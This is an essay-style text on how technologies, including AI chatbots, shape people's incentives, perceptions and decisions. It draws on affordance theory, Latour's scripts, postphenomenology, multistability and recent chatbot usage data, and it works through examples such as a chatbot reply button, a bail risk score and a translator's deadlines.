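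This affects how much of a structural change one should attribute to AI. Suppose a hundred competing firms adopt the same AI system and all cut staff. The system may have made the cuts possible, but the firms also share competitors, investors and labour laws, any of which might explain why they responded alike. Comparing them with organisations that use the same system but have no competitors, such as a tax office, would better show what the system itself contributed.

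A structural claim also does not need every user to respond in the same way. If the system let sixty of the hundred firms lower their prices and did nothing for the other forty, those forty would still face cheaper rivals. Variation between settings, such as Latham found between homes, is therefore compatible with a common pressure. The claim does need some estimate of how many users can act on the new possibility, which studies of single encounters like Ruth's cannot provide.

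The sociologist Tim Jordan raises this difficulty in a published dialogue, *Affordances, technical agency, and the politics of technologies of cultural production* (Neff, Jordan and McVeigh-Schultz). He finds the best case studies convincing as stories but is unsure what they establish about technologies in general. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use Woolgar's chapter to illustrate their field's neglect of method. They want researchers to replace "snapshot" studies with linked series of studies. For a structural claim, that would mean following one technology through many organisations for years.

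Gina Neff, Jordan's partner in the dialogue, suspects that scholars have "overcorrected" against technological determinism. Neff studied software for designing buildings and found that users often felt they had little control over it and rearranged their work around it. Experts can see ways to alter such systems, but most other people experience them as given. This fits the earlier cases, since Apollo 13 had a room full of engineers and Jim had a coordinator with a screwdriver, but Ruth was not free to change anything. Neff also points out that reshaping a technology takes time, and recalls Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. A firm setting its prices this year gains little from knowing that its industry might use the same software differently in twenty years.

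## How strongly a technology pushes: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse, allow

People who cannot alter a technology can often still ignore it, but some devices are much harder to ignore than others. An account of incentives needs a way to describe these differences. In 2016, the sociologist Jenny Davis and her co-author James Chouinard proposed a vocabulary for them, drawing on French work from the early 1990s about what designers build into objects.

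### Scripts and speed bumps

Designers have to guess at the skills, tastes and motives of the people who will use their products. In *The De-scription of Technical Objects* (1992), the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich argued that designers build these guesses into the object, and she called the result a "script". She rejected both technological determinism and social constructivism. *Theory and Description*, a later summary of the idea, compares Akrich's script to a film script, which guides a performance without fully determining it.

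Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, used Akrich's word "prescription" for the behaviour that a device imposes on people. In one example, a car flashes a red light and then sounds an alarm until the driver fastens the seat belt. Latour usually gave in after ten seconds. Engineers could go further and wire the belt to the ignition, so that the car would not start until the belt was fastened. If a driver then paid a mechanic to disconnect the sensor, the engineers could respond with a belt that fastens itself when the door closes. Each new design has the same aim but makes it harder to drive without a belt.

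Latour also noticed that the same device can affect people differently. A hydraulic door-closer stores energy from whoever pushes the door open, so his grandmother and small nephews could not get through the door without help.

Latour's best-known example is the speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he argued that a bump on a campus road changes the driver's reason for slowing down from protecting students to protecting the car's suspension. To an observer, the driver's behavior looks the same in both cases. In terms of incentives, the bump penalizes driving fast.

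### Six mechanisms and three conditions

*Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) sorts such pressures into six "mechanisms". The examples below come from the paper, so any websites are described as they were at the time.

| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The artefact pushes the user one way but leaves room to do otherwise | Facebook reminds new members to add a profile picture |
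| Demand | The artefact works only if the user meets a condition | Facebook will not complete a registration until the user selects a gender |
| Encourage | One action is easier or more inviting than the alternatives | "Like" and "Share" buttons make it easy to react to a post |
| Discourage | An action is possible but takes deliberate effort | Tinder's 500-character biographies and quick swipes work against choosing a partner carefully |
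| Refuse | An action is unavailable | Some cars will not lock while the engine is running, the key is in the ignition and the car is in park |
| Allow | An action is available, and the design favours neither doing it nor leaving it | Snapchat users can choose any filter and any recipient |

The verbs are figurative, but they show whether the artefact or the user starts the exchange. Requests and demands are "bids" that the artefact makes on the user. Encouraging, discouraging and refusing respond to something the user already wants to do, and allowing can be either a bid or a response. Several verbs can apply to one feature, since a form that demands an email address also refuses to proceed without one.

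Davis had tried out a four-verb version in a 2015 post on the blog The Society Pages. A student's question about the difference between a wooden privacy fence and a rope around a property prompted it. Both keep people out, but the rope is much easier to ignore. *Theorizing Affordances* added "discourage" and "refuse".

The framework was meant to correct two faults in earlier work, as Davis explained in an interview with Laddapong, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*. Many studies had treated an affordance as simply present or absent, although Warren's stairs had already shown that a climb can be easy, tiring or impossible. Studies had also written about "the user" as if all users were alike. The six mechanisms address the first fault, and three "conditions" address the second:

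- **Perception** is what a person knows about an artefact's functions. Gmail long hid its option to unsend an email behind several clicks. Davis and Chouinard did not know about it, so they count it as refused to them, although Gmail allowed it to others.
- **Dexterity** is the physical and mental ability to use a function. A staircase encourages or allows a walking person to reach the next floor and refuses a wheelchair user.
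- **Cultural and institutional legitimacy** is the support that norms and institutions give to a person's use. An unlicensed driver may know how to drive but has no right to. Many American women born before the 1950s had the right and the ability, yet never learned because driving was considered a man's business.

The conditions can also weaken a push. A sign saying a fence is electrified is a demand until someone sees cows leaning on the fence, and then it is only a request. Davis developed the framework in *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), which pays more attention to power and to whose interests a design serves.

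### One button, two employees

Suppose two companies answer customer complaints with the same email program. Clicking a button above each empty reply makes a chatbot draft an answer. Maria has answered complaints for ten years, and her employer lets staff use the button. Daniel started last week at the other company, which forbids using it because the complaints contain personal data.

Grades apply to actions, so one has to choose an action before grading. Here it is sending a reply that the chatbot drafted.

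| | Maria | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Knows the button and its usual mistakes | Sees the button but does not know its mistakes |
| Dexterity | Can spot and correct a wrong refund rule | Would miss some errors |
| Legitimacy | Has permission | Has been told not to |
| Grade | Encourage | Discourage |

Maria's grade is "encourage" because the button makes drafting easy but does nothing until she clicks it. The grade would be "request" if the program filled the reply box with a draft whenever she opened a complaint. It would be "demand" if the program blocked any reply that did not begin as a draft. Daniel's grade is "discourage" because the button still works for him, but it would become "refuse" if his employer removed the button.

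If Daniel has not read the policy, the button encourages him too, although neither the program nor the rule has changed. The framework handles this case awkwardly because its "perception" covers knowing what an artefact does, whereas Daniel doesn't know a rule about the artefact.

Maria and Daniel differ in both experience and permission, but in this case only permission determines the grade. If Maria's employer banned the button and Daniel's allowed it, her grade would become "discourage" and his "encourage". Experience would probably still affect what each of them does, because a newcomer who writes slowly has more time to save.

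### What the framework has found in AI interfaces

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, applied the framework to the features that let people give feedback on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI can use this feedback to train later models, so the features affect whose opinions count. In May 2023 Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, recruited through social media, online forums and a paid survey site. Of these, 76% had given an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment.

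They combined the survey with their own reading of the interface and used all six grades. The interface requests feedback on whether an answer is helpful, honest and harmless. It encourages quick ratings and comments about performance, discourages feedback from groups, and refuses changes to feedback once a user has sent it. It allows people to discuss ChatGPT elsewhere, such as on social media. It demands that people use ChatGPT before they can give feedback. This matters most for structural risk, because it excludes people who are affected by the technology but do not use it.

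Some grades have better support than others. The interface provides evidence that it "encourages ratings" independent of how often people gave them, since a rating takes one click and a comment requires a second step and some typing. If "encourages ratings" meant only that people often gave ratings, the argument would be circular in the way Rappert warned about.

The claim about performance is weaker. The 152 respondents who had written comments rarely did so to raise social or ethical concerns, although the comment box accepted any text and OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of harm. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the design of the features. They could be right, but the respondents may have cared more about performance, and the survey did not compare them with people using a different interface. Cooper and Zafiroglu also caution that their sample of early adopters does not represent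 ChatGPT's users.

*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) begins with a review of 27 articles. Seventeen were selected from the 295 records returned by a database search, and ten came from other sources. The harmful designs they described fell into four groups: familiar manipulative tricks such as nagging, humanlike features that invite misplaced trust, missing or misleading explanations, and interfaces so smooth that people act without thinking. About a quarter of the articles mentioned long-term effects, mostly as speculation.

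Ibrahim and colleagues then built a model of how such effects might develop, borrowing from the engineering theory of thermostats and other control systems. In simplified form:

I_sensed(t) = f(I(t), A)

O(t+1) = g(O(t), α · I_sensed(t))

Here O(t) is what the AI system shows at time t, and I(t) is the user's reaction. A is the affordance of the feature that collects the reaction, including its grade. The interface records I_sensed(t), which may differ from what the user meant, and α is the weight the system gives that record when producing the next output.

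One of their examples is TikTok's "not interested" button, which at the time appeared only after a user pressed "share" or held a finger on the screen. This design discouraged people from using the button. Suppose a teenager dislikes a video about extreme dieting but cannot find the button and watches to the end. The system records the viewing time as interest and recommends more such videos, which is the opposite of what the teenager wanted.

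This adds to the framework by explaining how a weak push could build up over many rounds. But the explanation is a set of hypotheses, which Ibrahim and colleagues recommend testing with experiments. They also limit the model to one person and one AI system, so it does not explain how effects on individuals add up to structural effects.

### Would two coders give the same grade?

A reader of Davis's 2015 post asked whether any objective standard determines which category applies or whether the choice is "inextricably subjective". The concern is reasonable because even published uses of the framework disagree. Davis and Chouinard class the speed bump as a request because a driver can still go fast. Latour had written that drivers cannot avoid slowing down unless they are willing to break their suspension, which sounds closer to a demand.

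The order of the grades is also unsettled. Ibrahim and colleagues rank "encourage" above "request", which they describe as a mild suggestion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), including Davis, put "request" above "encourage" in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. In the 2016 version, the two verbs differ mainly in whether the technology or the user acts first, so it does not clearly support either ranking.

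Coggins and colleagues applied the framework to OpenAI's document on how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities. They concluded that the document requests some evaluations and demands none, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no written rule could demand anything, yet Davis and Chouinard had counted Facebook's minimum age of 13 as a demand. Davis and Chouinard had also said that users can sometimes get around demands and refusals, as when a thief hot-wires a car. Coggins and colleagues instead define both as impossible to work around.

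Grades can also depend on whether the coder looks at the design or at the people using it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT's privacy settings from when users who wanted to keep their chat history but keep their chats out of training had to find a request form through a help page. None of the participants managed it. A coder reading the interface would write "discourage" because the option existed, while one watching the participants might write "refuse".

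Davis and Chouinard accept that the boundaries are porous and that readings can differ. Coggins and colleagues nonetheless call their method replicable, without reporting a test in which separate coders graded the same text. Such a test would be simple. Two people could independently grade a hundred combinations of feature, user and action, and then calculate Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

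κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agreed on 70 of the hundred cases and chance would produce 30 agreements, κ would be (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.57, which most researchers would call moderate. A weighted version of κ counts near misses as partial agreement, but it requires an agreed order of grades. Until someone runs such a test, the grades are better for describing a design than for comparing how strongly two designs push.

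### From grades to costs

To explain incentives, the grades would have to be translated into costs:

| Grade | Rough translation |
|---|---|
| Request | Ignoring the suggestion costs a little |
| Demand | Every alternative costs more than the user can pay |
| Encourage | The action costs less than its alternatives |
| Discourage | The action takes extra effort or carries a risk |
| Refuse | The action costs more than the user can pay |
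| Allow | The design leaves the relative cost as it was |

Measuring a technology's push by the burden it places on the user works well in some respects. Latour's seat-belt alarm annoyed him for every second he drove unbelted, and he buckled up after twenty seconds. Burdens can also be added together, whereas nobody knows how to add two requests and a discouragement.

Daniel's case shows how much the grades leave out. Suppose a reply takes him 12 minutes by hand and 6 minutes with the chatbot, including checking. Suppose also that he would find being caught about as bad as losing 600 minutes' pay. His incentive to use the button, in minutes, is then:

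time saved − (chance of being caught × penalty)

If the chance of being caught is 2%, this comes to 6 − 12 = −6, and he writes the reply himself. If the chance is 0.5%, it comes to 6 − 3 = +3, and he clicks. The break-even chance is 1%, yet "discourage" is the right grade in both cases. "Encourage" also covers gains of different sizes. If Maria needs 5 minutes by hand and 3 with the chatbot, she saves 2 minutes per reply, while Daniel would save three times as much if his employer lifted the ban. A claim that AI has changed everyone's incentives needs numbers like these, which the grades don't include.

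Describing refusal as an unaffordable price works fairly well for a locked car, because a thief with the right skills can still get in. It works poorly for a staircase that stops someone in a wheelchair, because they cannot climb it alone however hard they try.

Perception fits even less well, because making an option easier does not change what people do if they don't know it exists. Among the 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had used none of the three feedback features, about a third said they had not known about them, which was the most common explanation. Rating already took one click, so making it easier would hardly have helped, but a sentence telling these people about it might have.

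Legitimacy is partly a matter of the penalties that breaking a rule can bring. But Daniel might also obey because he thinks customers' personal data should stay private, in which case he would leave the button alone even if nobody could catch him. One could add a "moral penalty" to the formula to cover this, but could only set its size by watching what Daniel does, so it could not then explain his behaviour.

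Legitimacy also depends on what other people do. If Daniel sees his colleagues using the button, the rule may seem less binding to him, even if the official penalty and his chance of being caught stay the same.

If Latour is right, the speed bump replaces the driver's concern for the students with concern for the suspension, rather than just adding another reason to slow down. A driver who slows down only to protect the suspension has no reason to do so in a borrowed truck. A formula that treats the driver's values as fixed would also be incomplete, because it would include the risk of damage but not the change in what the driver cares about.

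## Technological mediation: how technologies shape what people perceive and decide

If a device can change what people care about, as Latour thought a speed bump does, an account of incentives needs a way to describe that change. Technological mediation is the way a technology that stands between a person and the world shapes what that person perceives, judges and does. Philosophers who study it call their approach postphenomenology. Don Ihde began developing this approach in the 1970s, and Peter-Paul Verbeek later extended it from perception to moral decisions.

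### Ihde's four relations

Phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded in the early twentieth century, studies how things appear in experience. Husserl held that consciousness always has an object, so nobody can describe a mind apart from what it perceives. Ihde kept this idea but added that some device usually stands between the mind and what it perceives. In *Postphenomenology* (2003), he broke with Husserl by replacing the inner "subject" with the acting body. He also wanted philosophers to join research and development teams instead of arriving after the damage was done.

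FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, describes four relations between people, technologies and the world. In the schemes below, an arrow points to what the person attends to.

| Relation | Scheme | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Perceives or acts through the device | Looking through a microscope |
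| Hermeneutic (interpretive) | human → (technology – world) | Reads the device to learn about the world | Reading an MRI scan of a brain |
| Alterity (otherness) | human → technology (world) | Deals with the device itself, somewhat as with another person | Getting money from a cash machine |
| Background | human (technology / world) | Lives with the device without attending to it | Sitting in a heated room |

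People can relate to the same device in different ways. A novice typist hunts for each key, while a trained one hardly notices the keyboard. Brey (2000), in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty*, objects that Ihde describes such experiences without explaining how they arise. Brey draws an explanation from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued that a person who learns to handle an object incorporates it into their sense of their own body. An experienced driver can therefore see whether the car will fit through a gap, much as people can see whether they will fit through a doorway. In Warren's terms, the driver has learned to compare the gap with the width of the car.

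Philosophers disagree about where chatbots fit among Ihde's four relations. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) treats the change from keyboards to spoken conversation with AI as a move from embodiment towards alterity, because people compose with the AI instead of through a tool. *Vibe-Creation* (2026) argues that generative AI fits none of the four, partly because people's intentions take shape during the exchange. That may mean chatbots shape their users more strongly than keyboards do, but it is a weak reason to add a fifth category, since Ihde's followers hold that every technology helps to form the person who uses it.

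Ihde (1979) maintained that no use of a technology is neutral, whichever relation applies. He meant that using a device always changes what a person experiences, not that the change is bad. The device amplifies part of what the person could experience and reduces the rest. For example, a dentist using a metal probe can feel a crack too fine for a fingertip, but cannot feel that the tooth is warm and wet.

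The claim is almost impossible to refute in this general form, since anything that conveys one aspect of the world leaves out others. It becomes informative when someone specifies what a particular device amplifies and reduces, and shows that people act differently as a result.

### Verbeek and the ultrasound scan

*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) built on Akrich's idea that designers write a script into an object. When engineers design a device that influences what people do, they partly answer the question of how people should act. Verbeek argued that they are therefore doing "ethics by other means".

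Verbeek's best-known example is ultrasound in pregnancy. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) describes the two scans that Dutch clinics then routinely offered. The first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of the fetus's neck fold, which doctors used, usually with a blood test, to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The second scan looked for defects. Clinics did it at 20 weeks because more defects are visible by then and Dutch law permitted abortion, under certain conditions, until week 24.

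Verbeek argues that ultrasound scans let people see into the womb and also present the fetus as a separate person. At 11 weeks a fetus is about 8.5 cm long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn. It seems to float in space, because the picture leaves out the mother's body. Later the parents can learn its sex and call it by name.

The scan also presents the fetus as a patient. Software measures its body and doctors translate the measurements into risks, so a defect becomes something the parents could have prevented. Parents who would once have waited for the birth now also decide whether to continue the pregnancy.

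These effects can work against each other. Seeing something that looks like a baby may strengthen the parents' attachment and discourage abortion, while discovering a defect may encourage abortion. Verbeek's main claim holds in both cases, because the parents face a decision they may never have asked for. Even couples who want only a due date may end up studying the practitioner's face for a reaction to the neck fold. Refusing the scan is also a decision, and it is harder to make where most people think refusing is irresponsible.

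It is less clear that the scans change what parents want. Measuring the neck fold gives only a probability of Down's syndrome, and parents who wanted certainty needed amniocentesis, a test with about a 1 in 250 risk of miscarriage. Verbeek infers that many parents cared more about ruling out Down's syndrome than about the risk of losing a healthy child.

An ordinary incentive account could explain the same behaviour. Suppose a couple dread an undetected case of Down's syndrome and a miscarriage equally. If they think the chance of Down's syndrome is 1 in 700, they will refuse a test that carries a 1 in 250 risk of miscarriage. If the scan puts the chance at 1 in 50, they will accept the test, although their wishes haven't changed. Verbeek also cites a newspaper report that the 20-week scan seemed to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. Information could explain this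 too, since the parents would not have known about the harelip without the scan.

Verbeek is more persuasive about how the decision arises and what it feels like. He writes partly from experience. A critical review in Public Discourse quotes his later statement that a scan "reorganized the relations" between his unborn child, his wife and himself.

### A risk score on a judge's screen

An affordance changes which options a person has and how difficult or expensive they are. Mediation can change what the person notices and wants, which explanations based on incentives usually treat as fixed. In the ultrasound case, it is easy to mistake such a change for the effect of new information, which those explanations can account for well.

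An invented example separates them. A judge has to decide whether to release a defendant until the trial, and a program displays the probability that the defendant will commit a crime in the meantime. Suppose the judge releases people whenever

p × H < D

where p is the probability of a crime, H is how bad the judge thinks the crime would be, and D is how bad the judge thinks it would be to lock the defendant up. If H is 100 and D is 20, the judge releases anyone whose probability is below 20%.

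The score could affect the judge in several ways:

- **As an affordance**, it lets the judge assess a defendant in a minute instead of spending an hour on the file. The judge can now get through more cases, or spend less time on each.
- **As information**, it could correct the judge's estimate. A judge who had guessed 25% would have detained the defendant, but releases them on seeing a score of 15%.
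- **As mediation**, it could change what the judge weighs. Suppose the judge had already guessed 15% and was going to release the defendant. The screen displays the danger prominently and says nothing about the job or the children that the defendant might lose. If D drops from 20 to 10 in the judge's mind, the threshold drops to 10%, and the judge detains the defendant.

The last two cases involve the same score but end in opposite decisions. Researchers could test for the difference by giving all judges the same file, including the facts about the job and the children. One group's summary screen would show only the probability, and the other's would show those facts beside it. If both groups estimated the same probability but the first detained more people, a change in that estimate could not explain the extra detentions.

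Programs that help to diagnose patients could affect doctors in a similar way. Rosenberger (2024), in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, describes work on these programs by the philosophers Bas de Boer and Olya Kudina. A doctor who uses one may start to treat the data it can process as the data that matter, and may have to decide how far to trust a result whose reasoning nobody can inspect. De Boer and Kudina also expect the meaning of "responsibility" to change as doctors delegate duties to the program. Measuring these possible effects would take a study like the one with the judges.

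The score could also put pressure on the judge without changing what the judge sees or values. If a released defendant commits a crime, a record marked "high risk" will make the judge look careless. Newspapers, voters and senior judges can pressure even a judge who never looked at the score.

### The charge of individualism

Several philosophers think postphenomenology overlooks this kind of pressure because it examines one user and one device at a time. Longo and Kudina (2026) review this criticism before answering it in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. David Kaplan warned in 2009 that the approach risks being "naïve to power" if it ignores political economy and history. Andrew Feenberg wanted it to study "humans–technology" relations, with "humans" in the plural, and Mark Coeckelbergh has similarly objected that it neglects wider structures.

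*Beyond Instrumentalism* (Lagdameo, 2023) summarises Feenberg's account of power, in which managers in modern societies can decide how an organisation runs regardless of what their subordinates or the surrounding community think. The resulting designs carry the biases of the people in charge, so Feenberg wants the public to take part in designing technology.

The criticism partly applies to Verbeek's work on ultrasound. He does discuss institutions, including abortion law and the norm in favour of scanning, and he notes that employers more readily give fathers time off for a scan than for a visit to the midwife. But he does not explain why a health service offers the scan to everybody, or who benefits.

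Who requires a scan sometimes matters more than what it shows. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require women to have an ultrasound and see the images before an abortion. The laws rest on the assumption that seeing the fetus affects the decision. A woman whom the state compels to look may see much the same image as a couple who ask for a picture, so a description of the image alone would leave out the compulsion.

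Verbeek has two replies. Drawing on Michel Foucault, he treats power as part of mediation itself, not as an outside force acting on it. He also argues, in a 2020 essay that Rosenberger quotes, that technologies "help to shape the issues around which publics can form themselves". Climate change is an example. In a talk subtitled "How many phenomenologists does it take to detect a Greenhouse Effect?", Ihde pointed out that detecting the effect takes instruments. Nobody can feel the planet's average temperature, so without thermometers and satellites there would hardly be a public that worries about climate change.

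This explains how millions of people come to share a concern, but not why they find it so hard to act on it. Each country gains from burning cheap fuel while the others cut back, no matter how people perceive the climate.

Rosenberger concedes that postphenomenology is not a political or social theory and has no account of democracy, rights or capitalism, so its users often combine it with theories that do. His study of frog dissection comes closer to addressing incentives. In many American and Canadian schools, dissecting a preserved frog is the standard biology lesson. Computer simulations therefore count as mere "alternatives" and imitate the dead frog, and a pupil who objects has to act as a conscientious objector. Refusing is hard partly because everyone else dissects, but mostly because of the school's rules and customs, and one would have to study the school to find out how hard it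 is.

### Asking a chatbot "describe me"

Longo and Kudina answer the critics more directly. They call the individualism of postphenomenology a "mirage" that appears only if one looks at a single moment of use. Their case is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them on the basis of their past conversations. This looks as private as any use of a technology could be, but Longo and Kudina find that it becomes public in four stages:

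1. People begin out of curiosity or a wish for recognition, and the fluent, approving answer makes them feel seen.
2. They notice that something is off. Adam Chandler, a blogger, wrote that his portrait "sounded like me without being about me". A journalist who asked for a picture of his life had to explain that he was a writer, not a photographer.
3. They post the portraits and compare them. In one Reddit thread, a user whom ChatGPT had called empathetic, thoughtful and occasionally self-critical remarked that this was "basically everyone on Reddit".
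4. Over time they learn how to prompt the model and what tone to expect, while the model changes through retraining and feedback.

In Ihde's terms, the chatbot amplifies some of a person's traits and reduces complexity and conflict. Longo and Kudina also draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that people become who they are by appearing before others and being open to their judgement. Longo and Kudina conclude that each portrait helps redefine how people may acceptably present themselves.

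The evidence is mainly the Reddit thread and a few blog posts, press articles and academic essays. It illustrates the first three stages well enough, although it excludes people who kept their portraits private. The fourth stage has the least support because it concerns habits that form over time, and these sources mostly record single occasions.

Longo and Kudina show that the critics were wrong to regard such encounters as purely private, but they explain only how people arrive at shared meanings. A shared standard of self-presentation becomes an incentive only when someone loses by ignoring it. They cite a report that students increasingly have ChatGPT write their personal statements, but they do not ask whether universities prefer the applicants who do so.

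When a technology changes how people perceive one another, it can change the incentives of those who don't use it, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology* suggests. A person with a mobile phone appears to others as "contactable". If most of an office carries phones, colleagues may start to expect replies in the evening, and then the one person without a phone looks unhelpful and may miss a promotion. How much that person stands to lose depends on how many colleagues now expect a reply and whether the manager is one of them.

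## Multistability: are AI's structural effects fixed or open to reinterpretation?

Philosophers of technology call a technology multistable when it supports several stable uses and meanings, but not unlimited ones. The phones in that office, for example, would work just as well if everyone ignored them after five o'clock. If AI is multistable, people might be able to undo its structural effects by using it differently. Whether they can depends on why one use becomes the norm and how many people would have to change how they use it.

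### From the Necker cube to the park bench

Ihde began with drawings such as the Necker cube, which seems to flip because either of two faces can look like the front. He noticed that it can also be seen as a flat picture of a six-legged insect in a six-sided cell of its web. As de Boer (2021) recounts in *Explaining multistability*, Ihde thought none of these readings was more adequate than the others.

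Ihde found the same variety in tools. English archers stood to draw longbows, while Mongol riders needed short bows they could use from the saddle, so there is no such thing as "the bow" apart from a way of fighting. In the 1930s, Australian gold prospectors left sardine cans in New Guinea, and local people wore them on their foreheads as ornaments.

The sardine can stayed the same while its use changed, whereas the longbow and the rider's bow are different objects built on one principle. Chatbots vary in both ways, since people find new uses for the same chat window and companies build different products on the same language model.

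Rosenberger asked how one use of a technology comes to prevail over others. A public bench affords both sitting and sleeping, but sitting is its dominant stability, meaning the use that has become usual in its setting. Many cities have fitted their benches with armrests or dividers that make it hard to lie down. These explain why fewer people sleep on benches, but not why sitting was already the usual use before cities added them.

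The sociologists of technology Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used a similar pair of concepts. In an early period of "interpretive flexibility", groups disagree about what a device is and engineers still build it in different ways. "Closure" ends that period. In the 1880s, some people admired the high-wheeled bicycle as fast and daring while others thought it dangerous, and the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle eventually became the standard design. Multistability has no such end point, because a finished bicycle can still be used as a clothes rack. If closure is the better model for AI, the first years of adoption matter most, but if multistability is, people may be able to change the usual uses later.

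### Why one use wins

The philosopher Kyle Whyte argued in 2015 that writers on multistability were making two kinds of claim. Imaginative multistability concerns how many ways one can see or use a thing, and anyone can check it by looking at a Necker cube or handling a glass bottle. Practical multistability concerns what people do in a practice the researcher does not belong to, so the researcher cannot check it by introspection. For example, relatives may see a brain-dead patient who is still breathing as alive, while doctors see the same body as a source of organs.

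The outsider's findings also depend on what they hold constant, which Whyte calls the "pivot". A researcher can follow the laptop through many settings, or stay in the classroom and compare the ways students use laptops there, as Jesper Aagaard did.

The distinction between imagined and actual uses matters for structural risk because alternative uses are easy to imagine. Anyone can list ways for a firm to use a chatbot without cutting staff, but the list is not evidence that firms with aggressive competitors use it in those ways.

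De Boer thinks Whyte's account doesn't explain why one use of a technology dominates, and looks for the explanation in the technology's surroundings as well as its material. People are drawn to use a hammer one way in a carpentry class and another way in a fighting club. Psychologists call such places, where people regularly do the same sort of thing together, "behaviour settings". People also learn the customs of a "form of life", a phrase de Boer takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein by way of recent work on affordances. For example, an academic could stage a fencing match on a table, but is more likely to type at it or, if tired, sleep on it.

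De Boer's best example is the speed bump, which the philosopher Alberto Romele had already used to criticise Latour. Drivers slow down partly because laws and customs keep them from getting out of the car and removing the bump. Without those laws and customs, the bump would not last. But the material also explains much of the effect, because even without police, a driver in a hurry would probably brake rather than dig up the concrete.

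The table is a weaker example. Rappert's warning about circular explanations also applies to norms, so the evidence for a norm against fencing should include something besides the absence of fencing, such as a reprimand.

De Boer concludes that existing forms of life limit how disruptive a new technology can be. How reassuring this is depends on the form of life. A hospital's customs might restrain its use of AI, while a firm that has always cut costs when it could will probably use AI to do the same.

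### Have the uses of chatbots settled?

Language models may be more open to reinterpretation than hammers and tables. Rost (2026) argues in *Co-Disclosing the Computer* that they generate new stabilities during use. In one imagined scenario, a user types "To Stephanie" in a blank workspace with no email program on the screen, and the system turns the page into an email with the address filled in. When the user mentions a shop in the message, the system offers to insert the couple's shopping list.

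Rost's paper is conceptual and includes no data on users. Rost also qualifies the argument by noting that training data, safety filters and interface design limit what the system proposes, and that users may never imagine a possibility it never offers. In one respect, users have less control than the owner of a hammer, because an AI company can change what its model proposes to everyone overnight, while a manufacturer cannot alter the hammers it has already sold.

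The largest public datasets suggest that people's uses of chatbots are still changing. In October 2026 OpenAI released figures based on a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month, which a language model had sorted by topic. These are the first and last months, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*:

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
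|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related messages on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Only part of this change in use can be reinterpretation, where people find new uses for the same tool. The users also changed, and the share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. The product changed too, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) links the growth of media requests to an image generator the company released in April 2026. Some programming has probably moved to business accounts or to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which the company's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out.

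The level of work use is also uncertain. Gizmodo reported on an earlier OpenAI study in which work use fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, already below the new figure for September 2026. Work use falls in both datasets, but they can't be combined into a single series.

Anthropic's figures for its Claude models cover a shorter period. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations since November, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. The academic calendar may account for some of that. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic, so people were spreading their use over more tasks, although coding still came first.

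Anthropic's later data fit de Boer's view that settings stabilise a use. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. That difference is twice the change between November and February.

Use also differed between products. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation, but in Claude Code, a programming tool, the median session took one prompt. Even when both products ran models from the same family, Claude Code made more of the decisions itself. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. But people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the comparison does not show that the product changed how they work.

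The mix of uses has therefore shifted and has not settled, though the broad pattern is steadier than it appears in the table. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts requests for information at about one message in five. Those requests, practical guidance and writing together make up roughly 70% of consumer messages.

Topics are a poor guide to structural effects. "Writing" includes both a birthday poem and an application for a job that two hundred other people want, but only the application puts pressure on strangers.

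### What one user can change

A hypothetical translator needs four days to translate a manual by hand, or one day if AI writes the first draft. While most translators work by hand, agencies allow five days, so the translator can work without AI and lose time but no contracts. Once most translators use AI, agencies allow two days, and anyone who still works by hand loses the job and its €600 fee.

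The translator is free to reinterpret the tool. They might use it only as a dictionary, or only to check finished work, and either could be a stable use that suits them better. But the deadline remains two days, because it depends on what agencies can get from other translators. The translator can't remove that constraint alone, the way someone can saw the armrest off a bench and sleep there whatever everyone else does.

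A tool can therefore be open to many uses while its structural effect stays the same. To change the effect, somebody has to change what most translators do or what agencies ask for. Translators could agree to refuse two-day jobs, but each of them would gain by breaking the agreement, and if only ten kept it, they might simply lose ten contracts. If clients decided that hurried translations contain too many mistakes, agencies would have their own reason to allow more time. A law could require a qualified person to check every line of a safety manual. The AI company could also raise its price until working by hand was competitive again.

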